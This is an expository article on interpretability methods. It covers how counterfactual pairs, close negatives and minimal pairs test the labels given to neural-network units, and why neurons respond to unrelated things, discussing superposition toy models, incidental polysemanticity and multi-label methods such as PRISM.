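Only 0.2 of the raw difference of 0.74 comes from the horse, so the raw difference makes the evidence for the label look stronger than it is. The other 0.54 is the effect of the grass, 0.6, multiplied by the 90-percentage-point difference in how often grass appears.

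Specificity and sensitivity would not reveal the problem either. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit is active on exactly the pictures with grass. If half of all the pictures show a horse, the label "horse" has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.95. The label "grass" would score 1.0 on both, but researchers would have to mark which pictures contain grass to find that out.

In this example, removing the horse has the same effect with and without grass, so one average describes it well. But suppose the unit had an activation of 0.9 for a horse on grass and 0.1 for everything else. Removing the horse would then lower the activation by 0.8 on grass and leave it unchanged elsewhere. The average of these two effects is 0.4, which describes neither, and it would change if more or fewer of the pairs included grass. "Horse on grass" would be a better label than "horse" or "grass" alone, but showing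 this requires testing all four combinations, with and without each.

### How many findings fail the test

The largest recent test of this kind concerns the human brain. Neuroscientists often say that a brain region represents faces or food because it responds strongly to pictures of them, which is the same inference as labelling a unit by its top examples. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, checked such claims for 260 visual concepts. They used an encoding model, a network that predicts from an image how strongly each small piece of a person's visual cortex would respond in a scanner.

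For each concept, the researchers generated pictures that show it and pictures of related things that often accompany it, such as a beach or a wave for "person surfing". They also had an image editor remove or replace the concept in some of the original pictures, in up to ten ways per picture. To pass, a region had to respond more to the original than to the edit that activated it most. More than 70 per cent of the regions that activation-based methods had selected failed this test. For the 50 top concepts, regions chosen by activation alone had an average activation of 2.76 on generated pictures of the concept, but a margin of only 0.44 over the edit that activated them most.

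Comparing each picture with its strongest edit is stricter than measuring a mean effect. If the responses to ten edits are normally distributed, the highest is about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, so a region with a real but modest effect can fail the test. Most of the responses are also predictions, though Golbari and colleagues check their findings against measured brain data where suitable pictures exist. For these reasons, we can't apply the 70 per cent figure to labels on network units, but it does show that a strong response to a concept often persists when that concept is removed.

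### Curves drawn to order

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020), an older paper, makes the most thorough case for a single kind of unit. It studies neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seem to respond to curves, each preferring a particular orientation. The paper concentrates on neuron 3b:379, which was active in 11 per cent of cases. Many of the images that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so someone who looked only at those images might have labelled it "clocks".

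Photographs of curves don't come with their radius and orientation attached, so the researchers drew their own. Simple drawings of a curve, with no clock anywhere, produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. (The two-by-two design also calls for clocks without curves, such as digital ones.)

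Rotating an image made each neuron's activation rise and fall in a bell-shaped curve around its preferred angle. As one neuron's activation fell, another's rose, and together the neurons covered all orientations. Testing many values of a property is more informative than testing only two, because it shows how the activation varies with the property, not just that it does.

The label "any shape at the right orientation" was harder to rule out, because the neurons tolerated a wide range of radii and even responded weakly to straight edges. To test it, the researchers drew angles. An angle activated a neuron when one side lined up with the neuron's preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. The researchers then rounded off the angles step by step, and the strongest activation rose with each step. A neuron that responded only to orientation would not have distinguished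 the rounder shapes from the sharper ones in this way.

Neuroscientists had long used drawn shapes to test brain cells. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (2018) used the 362 shapes from one such study to test units in an image classifier. *Curve Circuits* (2021) used drawn curves to compare InceptionV1's neurons with ones the researchers had built by hand from what they had learned about the network's weights. The two sets responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations, which is good evidence that the researchers understood what the neurons compute as well as what activates them.

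### Minimal pairs of sentences

In text, a counterfactual pair is usually called a minimal pair. "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" and "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel" differ in one phrase but contradict each other, so a unit labelled "negation" should respond differently to them. It should respond the same way to "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", which differ only in word order.

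*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) takes these examples from existing test sets and uses such pairs to study whole-sentence activations in 16 models. For each model, the paper computes how much the activations differ between every two sentences in a set. Two models have an alignment of 1 if these differences rank in the same order in both, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Wu and Khosla then replace the sentences in one model with their altered partners and measure how far the alignment falls. If it hardly falls, the agreement between the models did not depend on the altered property.

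Reversing who did what to whom, altering the sentence structure, or switching the order of two sentences barely changed the alignment. Changing the logic, as in the bicycle example, lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. Wu and Khosla conclude that the models' agreement depends largely on shared words for the first three kinds of change, and that for logic it also reflects the sentence's meaning.

The logical pairs change a word ("nobody" for "a person") while the reversed pairs may change none, so the new word could account for some of the fall. Wu and Khosla reply that the effect is smallest in the first layer and grows through the middle of the network, whereas a purely lexical difference would already be present at the start. This makes the lexical explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. The measure also averages activations over all the words in a sentence, so a few units could track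 who advised whom without changing the score much.

A separate experiment shows that the models' agreement depends on word order. Alignment between models was 0.47 on intact sentences. It fell to 0.44 when one model received paraphrases and to 0.22 when it received the original words in random order.

### Close negative examples

Texts that activate a sparse autoencoder latent often have no obvious property to edit. Researchers can instead look for existing texts that resemble the activating ones but leave the latent inactive. These close negative examples are useful even if they aren't exact pairs, as long as they fit the wrong label and not the right one.

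For the earlier latent that is active only on leases, the vague label "legal text" did almost as well as "leases" when the inactive passages were chosen at random. Suppose the test instead compares 100 leases with a mix of 100 employment contracts and court rulings. A scorer using "legal text" will expect all 200 passages to activate the latent and will get half of them right. A scorer using "leases" will get all 200 right.

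In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test labels on sentences that do not activate the feature but are similar to ones that do. They report that these sentences falsify labels more effectively than the negatives used in earlier methods. They also argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to leave out polysemanticity, so they write each label as a structured set of components, which can name several unrelated properties, and refine it over several rounds.

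*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds close negatives another way, by taking passages on which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. For example, if a latent for leases and a latent for employment contracts have nearly the same direction, the passages that activate only the second are the ones that the label of the first has to exclude. The paper has two language models write labels and test each other's, so that neither tests its own.

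Close negatives have their own weakness, because researchers choose them from texts that don't activate the latent. If a latent for leases misses half of all leases, the inactive texts most similar to its activating ones will be other leases, and the correct label will score no better than 50 per cent. A low score on close negatives can therefore mean either that the label is too broad or that the latent has low sensitivity. Reading the negatives would usually show which is true, but not always. When Tian and colleagues generated texts that failed to activate a latent, human judges could not distinguish most of them from real examples.

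An automated agent can also write its own test inputs. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe SAGE, a system that proposes several labels for a latent, designs experiments to test them, and revises the labels based on the results. Because the agent sees the competing labels before it chooses the inputs, it can choose ones that distinguish between them. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, test latents labelled "reasoning" in a similar way, by inserting tokens into text that contains no reasoning and paraphrasing text that does.

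### The same number in different pictures

A label can pass every pair in a test and still be too broad if all the pairs come from one kind of input. A change from two to three, for example, can be shown with handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots or rendered spheres. If the test uses only handwritten digits, a unit that changes whenever a 2 becomes a 3 might represent the number or just the shape of the numeral.

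Sonthalia and colleagues tested this on 46 vision models and ten changes, including two to three, clean to dirty, and dog to horse. For each kind of picture, they took many pairs and subtracted the model's activations for one value, such as clean, from its activations for the other, such as dirty. They measured how closely these differences pointed the same way by averaging the cosine between each difference and the mean of the others. This score is 1 if all the differences are parallel and 0 if they are unrelated.

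Within a single kind of picture, a direction was more consistent than chance in 99.1 per cent of tests. Across two kinds, the share fell to 52.2 per cent. It was 99.3 per cent for changing a dog to a horse, but only 46.9 per cent for changing two to three. The researchers suggest that this is because a horse keeps its shape in a photograph and a sketch, whereas three fingers and the numeral 3 have no visual cue in common.

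For the step from two to three, one model trained only to classify images scored 0.45 to 0.59 within each kind of picture. Across kinds, eight of the 12 comparisons were indistinguishable from chance and the other four were at most 0.05. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, beat chance in all 12, but scored only 0.08 to 0.29 across kinds, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within them. The label "three" on a direction found using digits would therefore be badly wrong in the first model and only partly right in CLIP.

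### Approximate matching

The pairs in this study are approximate because no photograph of a handwritten 3 matches one of a handwritten 2 in everything but the digit. Within each kind of picture, Sonthalia and colleagues paired every image of a 2 with a different image of a 3 to minimize the total distance between their activations. This assumes that images with similar activations are also alike in style, stroke width and everything else that should stay fixed. They list the approximation among the limitations of their work.

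One-to-one matching has a further consequence that is easy to miss. If every image in both groups gets a partner, the mean difference over the pairs equals the difference between the two group averages, however cleverly the matching pairs them. Take 100 horse pictures, 95 of them with grass, and 100 other pictures, 5 of them with grass. The best possible matching gives 10 pairs that agree about the grass, each with a difference of 0.2, and 90 pairs in which only the horse picture has grass, each with a difference of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8:

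(10 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.8) / 100 = 0.74

This is the raw difference again. Discarding the 90 bad pairs would give the right answer, 0.2, but leave only a tenth of the data.

The same holds for the directions in the number study. Each direction is the difference between two group averages for one kind of picture, so it includes anything else on which the groups differ. If photographs of dirty kitchens tend to be darker than those of clean ones, the "dirty" direction will partly be a "dark" direction. The near-universal success within one kind of picture is therefore weak evidence that the models encode the concept. Transfer across kinds is stronger, because an accidental difference between two groups of kitchens is less likely to recur between two groups of carpets.

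### Edits that change several things at once

Editing an image or a sentence avoids the matching problem, but an edit seldom changes only its target. An image editor that erases a horse has to fill in what was behind it, and may alter the light or add more grass. Golbari and colleagues use a second model to verify that the concept is absent from the edited picture, but that check would not catch changes to the background.

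Sentences can also be hard to change in only one respect. Wu and Khosla, for example, turn "which athlete the team had recruited" into "which team the athlete had joined". Swapping only the nouns would have made the athlete recruit the team, so the verb had to change too.

A partial answer is to check what should have stayed the same. For their paraphrases, Wu and Khosla had a second language model look for changes in quantity, negation, time, place, cause and several other respects, and regenerated the pairs that failed. They also built groups of sentences that share one property and vary in the rest. For five properties they kept 37,500 such sentences and, according to their logs, rejected at least 29,780. Some properties were evidently much harder to hold fixed than others. Groups that had to keep the same grammatical form while every content word changed accounted for 16,048 of the rejected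 sentences, while groups that had to keep the same context accounted for only 27.

Simulators give more control over how inputs differ. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) renders traffic scenes in the driving simulator CARLA so that the images in each set differ only in the state of one concept. This method works only for properties that the simulator can control.

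Even with a perfect simulator, a researcher who removes an object from a scene must decide whether to remove its effects too. Suppose a horse in sunlight casts a shadow. If the researcher removes both, the two images differ in two respects, and a unit that responds to shadows could be mistaken for a horse unit. If she removes only the horse, the image contains a shadow that nothing in the scene could have cast. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which uses pairs of texts to evaluate its method, explicitly allows concepts to depend on one another in arbitrary ways. When concepts are dependent, changing one while holding the rest fixed is a different test from changing one and letting its effects follow. To rule out the shadow as the unit's content, the researcher needs the first test, even though the resulting image is unrealistic.

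### Unnatural inputs

Unnatural images can mislead because a network may respond to an impossible shadow, a smudge left by the editor or a horse on a blank background in ways unrelated to its ordinary behaviour. The drawn curves that raised activations by 24 standard deviations were also far outside the range of normal photographs. They show what the neuron can respond to, but photographs are needed to find out what it usually responds to. Cammarata and colleagues used both, and one of them sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations.

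A control edit helps separate the effect of the property from the effect of the editing. Suppose erasing the horse from a picture lowers a unit's activation from 0.9 to 0.5, and erasing a rock of similar size from the same picture lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7. The erasing itself could then account for about half of the 0.4 drop, so 0.2 is a fairer estimate of the horse's effect.

In text, one can measure how much unnaturalness matters by making inputs unnatural in steps. Wu and Khosla compared natural sentences, which have both meaning and structure, with lists of real words (meaning alone), sentences whose content words are invented, or "jabberwocky" (structure alone), and lists of invented words (neither). The alignment between models was 0.31 with neither, 0.34 with structure alone and 0.38 with meaning alone. If the two effects were additive, natural sentences would score 0.31 + 0.03 + 0.07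 = 0.41. They scored higher, since even sentences with one invented word scored about 0.48. Structure therefore raises alignment more when the words mean something, and an experiment with invented words alone would have underestimated its effect.

### Properties that cannot be separated

Some cells of a two-by-two table are logically impossible to fill. If the two properties are "horse" and "animal", for example, no picture can show a horse that is not an animal. A researcher can still test whether a unit represents horses or animals in general by replacing the horse with a cow. If the activation stays the same, "horse" is too narrow. But she cannot keep the horse and remove the animal, so the effect of "animal" within pictures of horses is undefined.

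*Curve Detectors* reports that curve-detecting neurons respond to a wider range of orientations when a curve is tighter. The paper explains that a tight curve contains more orientations than a nearly straight one, and a full circle contains all of them. Curvature and orientation therefore can't vary independently over part of their range, so a table of their separate effects would be incomplete.

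Comparing pairs of inputs doesn't help if two properties occur together in all of them. Every triangle has three sides and three corners, so no pair of triangles can show whether a unit represents the sides or the corners. Figures that have only one of these properties might show this. Three lines that don't touch have no corners, and three corners with the middle of each side missing have no complete sides. If the unit is active on only one of these figures, that suggests which part of a triangle it detects, although the network may never have been given such inputs before. Researchers can also trace the computation through the weights, as in the work on curve circuits. If the unit adds up the outputs of corner detectors, that is some reason to prefer the label "corners".

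### Which inputs count as nearby

A test of a label is too strict if it requires a neuron's activation to stay the same under every change that leaves the labeled property intact. Cammarata and colleagues found that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could move a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, and they expect that changes to individual pixels could have a larger effect. If one such change were enough to refute a label, the label "curve" would fail for some of the best-understood neurons in the field, and probably no label would pass.

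The review *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) distinguishes two uses of altered inputs. Adversarial counterfactuals are almost indistinguishable from the original and are meant to make the network fail, so they measure its robustness. Causal counterfactuals show how the scene would have looked if one thing in it had been different. Causal counterfactuals seem more relevant to finding out what a unit usually responds to, as does averaging over many pairs of original and altered inputs instead of taking the single worst case.

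The researcher still has to choose what to put in place of the horse. A unit for large four-legged animals might fall from 0.9 to 0.1 when empty grass replaces the horse, but stay at 0.9 when a cow does. The effect of the horse is then 0.8 measured against grass and zero measured against a cow. Both figures are correct, much as integrated gradients can give two correct scores with two baselines. A pair of inputs can separate two labels only if the labels predict different results for that pair. The researcher therefore has to think of the rival label before choosing the pair, because the label "horse" will pass if the only comparison is with grass.

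Researchers still make this choice when a program picks the nearest inputs, because they must choose how to measure distance. Wu and Khosla found that the alignment between two models was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences drawn from the web, but about 0.10 among the closest neighbours (50 out of 10,000 sentences). Some of this drop is expected because distances that are all small are harder to rank consistently. But it also suggests that one model's close neighbours may not be close for another. If researchers use a separate embedding model to pick close negative sentences, it may pick ones that the network under study already keeps far apart, and the label will pass the test too easily.

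## Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Testing a unit on altered inputs sometimes shows that it responds strongly to things with nothing obvious in common, so no single label fits. The best-known case is neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues reported that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately, so they ruled out a single property common to all three.

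The network's weights suggested how such mixtures come about. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by combining signals for windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car signal feeds several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Photographs of dogs seldom contain cars, so Olah and colleagues thought later layers could still distinguish the two.

Researchers have found similar mixtures in language models. In 2020 Mor Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small model. When Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the labels explained more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. The rest need not all be mixtures, because a label can also explain little if it is poor or if GPT-4 poorly simulates the neuron's activation from it.

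*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 recognises French text as well as one with k = 100, a single neuron carries the information. In the middle layers of seven language models, properties of the wider context often seemed to have a dedicated neuron. In the early layers, detecting a phrase such as "social security" typically required several neurons, each of which also responded to other phrases. Together, such neurons can still identify a phrase precisely. If one neuron responds to "social security" and "blood pressure", and another to "social security" and "high school", only "social security" activates both.

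### Polysemanticity and superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about a unit, while superposition is the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, though people often use the two words interchangeably. If a layer does this, some of its neurons must be polysemantic, because 1,000 neurons can't carry 2,000 features at one feature each. Finding polysemantic neurons doesn't establish superposition, since neurons can also become mixed in a layer with more neurons than features.

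The remedy depends on why the neuron responds to unrelated things. If a layer has no more features than dimensions, and the features' directions are orthogonal, rotating the axes is enough to separate them. Under superposition, no rotation can separate them, so researchers use sparse autoencoders.

### Three features in two dimensions

In their 2022 toy model, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list h and then rebuild it:

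h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Suppose there are three features and two dimensions, that b is zero, and that the three directions point 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's readout is the activation along its direction. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, so an active feature makes the other two readouts negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero.

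| Active features | Stored vector h | Readout before ReLU | Readout after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single feature comes back exactly. Two together come back at half strength, and three together cancel completely.

We can now add a unit that reads the direction (−1, 0), opposite to feature 1, and applies a ReLU. It outputs 0 for feature 1 and 0.5 for either feature 2 or feature 3. If feature 2 is cat faces and feature 3 is car fronts, this unit behaves much like 4e:55, although cats and cars share nothing except their position relative to this axis.

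The arrangement works well when features are rare. If each is active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, then 14.3 per cent of inputs have at least one active feature and 0.7 per cent have more than one. Features therefore interfere with each other on only about 5 per cent of the inputs where any feature is active. If active features have a value of 1, the total squared error across the three features averages about 0.004 per input. Giving two features an axis each and dropping the third would produce an average error of about 0.05, roughly twelve times as much. If each feature were active half the time, sharing would produce an average error of 0.56, compared with 0.25 for dropping one feature and always guessing 0.5 for it.

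Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in networks that learned their own feature directions. They trained networks to store five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

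The pentagon has a new problem, because neighbouring directions overlap positively. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of a network that receives "dog" and "heart" together and mistakes them for "apple". This happens in the pentagon when "apple" lies between the other two, because its readout is then 0.62, while "dog" and "heart" each have a readout of 0.19. A negative b can remove the small false readouts that a single feature causes, but it doesn't correct this error.

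Real layers can store more features because they have more dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.01, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If 25 other features are active at full strength, their overlaps add random noise of about √25 × 0.01 = 0.05 to the readout of any one feature. The noise depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the layer stores.

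It also matters which features occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interference between two features as a product:

interference = overlap × share of inputs with both active × average product of their strengths

For features 1 and 2 above, this is −0.5 × 0.0025 × 1 = −0.00125. If they always occurred together, on the same 5 per cent of inputs, it would be −0.025, twenty times as large. Two features that never occur together don't interfere, however much their directions overlap. Superposition should therefore favour mixtures of things that rarely appear in the same picture, which may be partly why cats and car fronts seem unrelated to people. Costa and Tolooshams tested their measure on sparse autoencoders, so their experiments don't show how the underlying networks arrange their features.

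The toy model has a similar limit. It shows that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse and the model has fewer dimensions than features. But the researchers created those features and set their sparsity, and nobody has a list of the features a real network needs. Elhage and colleagues say only that superposition may also occur in practice.

### Which features get a dimension to themselves

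Adam Scherlis and colleagues asked in 2022 how a network should divide its dimensions among features. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

capacity of feature i = (vᵢ · vᵢ)² / Σⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature the network ignores has a capacity of 0. Each of the three features at 120 degrees has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. Their capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and no arrangement can have a higher total.

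Capacity is thus a budget, and the network does best by spending it where it reduces the loss most. Suppose four features with importances of 10, 3, 2 and 1 compete for two dimensions, and that extra capacity reduces the loss at a rate of

importance × (1.5 − capacity the feature already has)

The most important feature gets a whole dimension, because even at a capacity of 1 its rate is 10 × 0.5 = 5, higher than any other feature's. The features of importance 3 and 2 share the remaining dimension, with capacities of 0.7 and 0.3. At those capacities both rates are 2.4, so moving capacity from one to the other would gain nothing. The least important feature gets no capacity, since its rate never exceeds 1.5, which is below 2.4.

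The numbers are invented, but Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern in their own toy model. The most important features each got their own dimension, less important ones shared dimensions, and the network did not represent the least important. Sharing was more common when the inputs were sparse, and it depended on the architecture. This pattern would explain the difference between layers that Gurnee and colleagues observed. The language of a passage affects the prediction of nearly every word in it, so it may be worth a dedicated neuron, while a particular two-word phrase matters only occasionally.

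### Mixing without a shortage

A neuron can respond to two features because neither lies along its axis. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores one feature along (0.71, 0.71) and another along (0.71, −0.71). The directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition, yet the first neuron fires at 0.71 for both features. In a part of the network with no nonlinear step, such as the residual stream, there is no reason to expect features to line up with the axes.

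A ReLU makes it useful for the network to align its features with its neurons. In this example, it turns the −0.71 into zero, so the second feature produces (0.71, 0). Later layers can still recover either feature when it occurs alone. The second neuron's activation gives the first feature, and the first neuron's activation minus the second's gives the second feature. When both features are active, the activations are (1.41, 0), and the same calculation gives zero for the first feature and twice the correct value for the second. This error occurs only when both features are active, so if that rarely happens, training puts little pressure on the network to align them with its neurons.

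Some calculations also require mixed neurons. A network can multiply x and y using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

with some neurons approximating each square. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find that the neurons for (x + y)² respond to both, and might call them polysemantic. One could equally say that they represent a single property, the sum.

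A neuron can also come to respond to unrelated features by accident. In 2023 Victor Lecomte and colleagues described this "incidental polysemanticity" in small networks with more than enough neurons for their features. They penalised activity during training, which tends to concentrate each feature on one neuron, usually the one with the largest random starting weight for that feature. The same neuron can have the largest starting weight for two features. If 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so on average about five pairs will share one. Training separates a pair whose weights have the same sign, because the two features interfere with each other's readouts. If the signs are opposite, a ReLU at the output removes the interference and the pair stays together.

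One way to tell these causes apart is to widen the layer. Going from 1,000 neurons to 10,000 reduces the expected number of accidental pairs from five to about 0.5, and superposition should fade once the layer has as many dimensions as there are features. But features that simply don't line up with individual neurons can stay that way however wide the layer becomes.

Architecture may be another cause. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the 2020 paper that made 4e:55 famous, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's mixed neurons. He reports that almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were interpretable, but that 99 to 100 per cent were after architectural improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged. If a shortage of neurons had been the cause, those changes should not have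 been enough. The last layer may be an easy case, though, because it has 1,024 channels and the network sorts images into about 1,000 classes, which is roughly one channel per class.

### One unfamiliar property

A mixed response may also come from a single property that the researcher doesn't recognise. For example, a network that models gases might have a unit for entropy. Someone who had never heard of entropy would see the unit's activation rise when a gas is heated, and also when two gases mix at a constant temperature. If she labelled the unit "heating; mixing", it would look polysemantic, but only because she lacked the concept that connects the two cases.

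Cammarata thinks this is what happened with 4e:55. Looking again at images he had seen hundreds of times, he concluded that the neuron detects a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. He now believes that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that respond to poses shared by different kinds of objects.

Finding a single description that covers both cats and cars proves little, because people can find something in common between almost any two things, and "cat face or car front" is also a single description. "V shape" is the better label if it correctly predicts the neuron's responses to inputs that weren't used to choose it and for which "cat face or car front" predicts the wrong response. Some evidence of this kind exists. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables,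 but not for a dobermann's face or a snail shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the nose of a bullet train also activates it and that round shapes inhibit it.

These cases show that the neuron responds to more than cats and cars, but not that it responds only to the V. To show that, we would also need to test cats and cars photographed with no V visible, and to measure the size of each response. If a plain V produced a fifth of the activation that a cat's face does, most of the response would still be unexplained. Cammarata seems to have moved away from the view that only the V matters. HeadTopics reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V as their common feature.

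Other evidence could come from the weights. A V detector should combine lines and edges that meet at an angle, whereas a true mixture would add the outputs of separate detectors for cat faces and car fronts. The neuron's effect on later layers is less informative because a V detector and a cat-and-car neuron would both raise the scores for "cat" and "car", though their effects on the scores for classes such as "bullet train" should differ.

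Retraining the network from several random starts would help too. Under superposition, many arrangements work almost equally well, so a second network would probably pair cats with something else. If most of the new networks also had a neuron that responded to both cat faces and car fronts, chance would be a poor explanation for the pairing.

The search for a common property also needs a control, because a plausible common theme is weak evidence by itself, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' test with random directions showed. Researchers could mix the top images of two unrelated neurons, ask people for a property that covers them all, and test their labels on new images. "V shape" should predict responses much better than these labels do.

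An unfamiliar property is easier to find if researchers don't choose all the test images. Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* describes work by Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce on neurons in the primate visual system. They let the neurons' responses shape the images that an AI generator produced. They found patterns in what activates the neurons that they might have missed with hand-picked photographs, although someone still has to describe the generated images in words.

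Cammarata explains most language model neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses containing Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Decoding the addresses revealed "pr" words, and so did translating the Bengali.

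One neuron's responses fit a single property, "text that stands for a 'pr' word in any script", which researchers can test on scripts they haven't tried. The other neuron responds to both "do it yourself" and arbitrary words containing "iy", which have no such property in common. The chain explains how that neuron came to respond to both, but their shared history doesn't mean the neuron represents a single thing.

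In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Counting poles hides one form of superposition, because a neuron that stored two unrelated features in opposite directions would count as two poles with one job each.

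Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading these results as a rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent. The 1.7 per cent counts whole neurons in GPT-2 XL whose labels passed a numerical test, while the 90 per cent is a judgement about poles in a different model. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison, in which Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70 per cent of 500 randomly sampled GPT-2 XL neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the larger uncertainty is over what counts as one main meaning.

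Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata sets that standard too low. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. His examples are a good reason to look harder for a common property before calling a neuron polysemantic, but they don't show that superposition is rare in language models.

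### Giving one unit several labels

Most automatic labelling methods produce one description per unit, so they can't cover a unit that responds to several unrelated things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that produces five. PRISM takes 1,000 passages spread evenly over the top 1 per cent of a unit's activations. A sentence-embedding model turns each passage into a vector that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each group based on its 20 most strongly activating passages.

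PRISM measures how mixed a unit is by embedding its five labels and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs. A low average means the labels are far apart in meaning. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, PRISM gave a score of 0.38, and human participants who rated the coherence of its labels gave 0.40. Kopf and colleagues report good agreement overall, though the study had only seven participants and eight units.

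They also tested whether the labels predict activation. A language model wrote ten texts to fit each label, and the score is the chance that one of these activates the unit more strongly than a random text does. The single-label method in the table is Bills and colleagues' for GPT-2 XL and, for the other models, a later one that combines evidence from inputs and outputs.

| Units | Single label | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
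|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE latents | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the best of PRISM's five labels, but comparing it with a single label gives PRISM five attempts against one. With only ten texts per label, a meaningless label's score would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the best of five such labels would average about 0.61. The result for GPT-2 XL is too high for chance to explain, so at least one of the five labels usually describes something that activates the neuron. On average, though, PRISM's labels did no better than a single label. Using more clusters raised the best score and lowered the average, which could be due to finer distinctions or to the larger number of attempts.

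The SAE results are harder to interpret. The paper's formula gives no credit for ties, and a latent that is inactive on both texts produces a tie. If the reported scores follow the formula as written, rarely active latents would score below 0.5 even with a meaningless label, which might explain the 0.43.

PRISM also can't distinguish a neuron that responds to a mixture of things from one that detects a single unfamiliar property. It groups passages by topic and compares the labels by their ordinary meaning, so it would rate "cat faces" and "car fronts" as very different even if the neuron detected only V shapes. OpenAI had listed a GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, and PRISM's labels for it included "quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods" and "indefinite articles". PRISM counts these as distinct concepts, but "a" and "three" can both indicate how many of something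 there are.

The fixed number of clusters causes a further problem, as Kopf and colleagues acknowledge. Every unit gets five labels, whether it has one content or eight. The similarity score can detect when a unit has only one, because its labels should be nearly identical, but nothing indicates that a unit with eight has three contents left unlabeled.

*NeuronScope* (2026) instead starts from broad guesses about what activates a neuron. Language-model agents break each guess into simple components, group these into separate meanings, and repeatedly revise the description of each meaning according to how the neuron responds, so a bad description can be corrected. But because the agents separate the meanings before refining the descriptions, they could write three accurate descriptions of the "pr" neuron, one each for English, Bengali and Base64, and miss what the three have in common.

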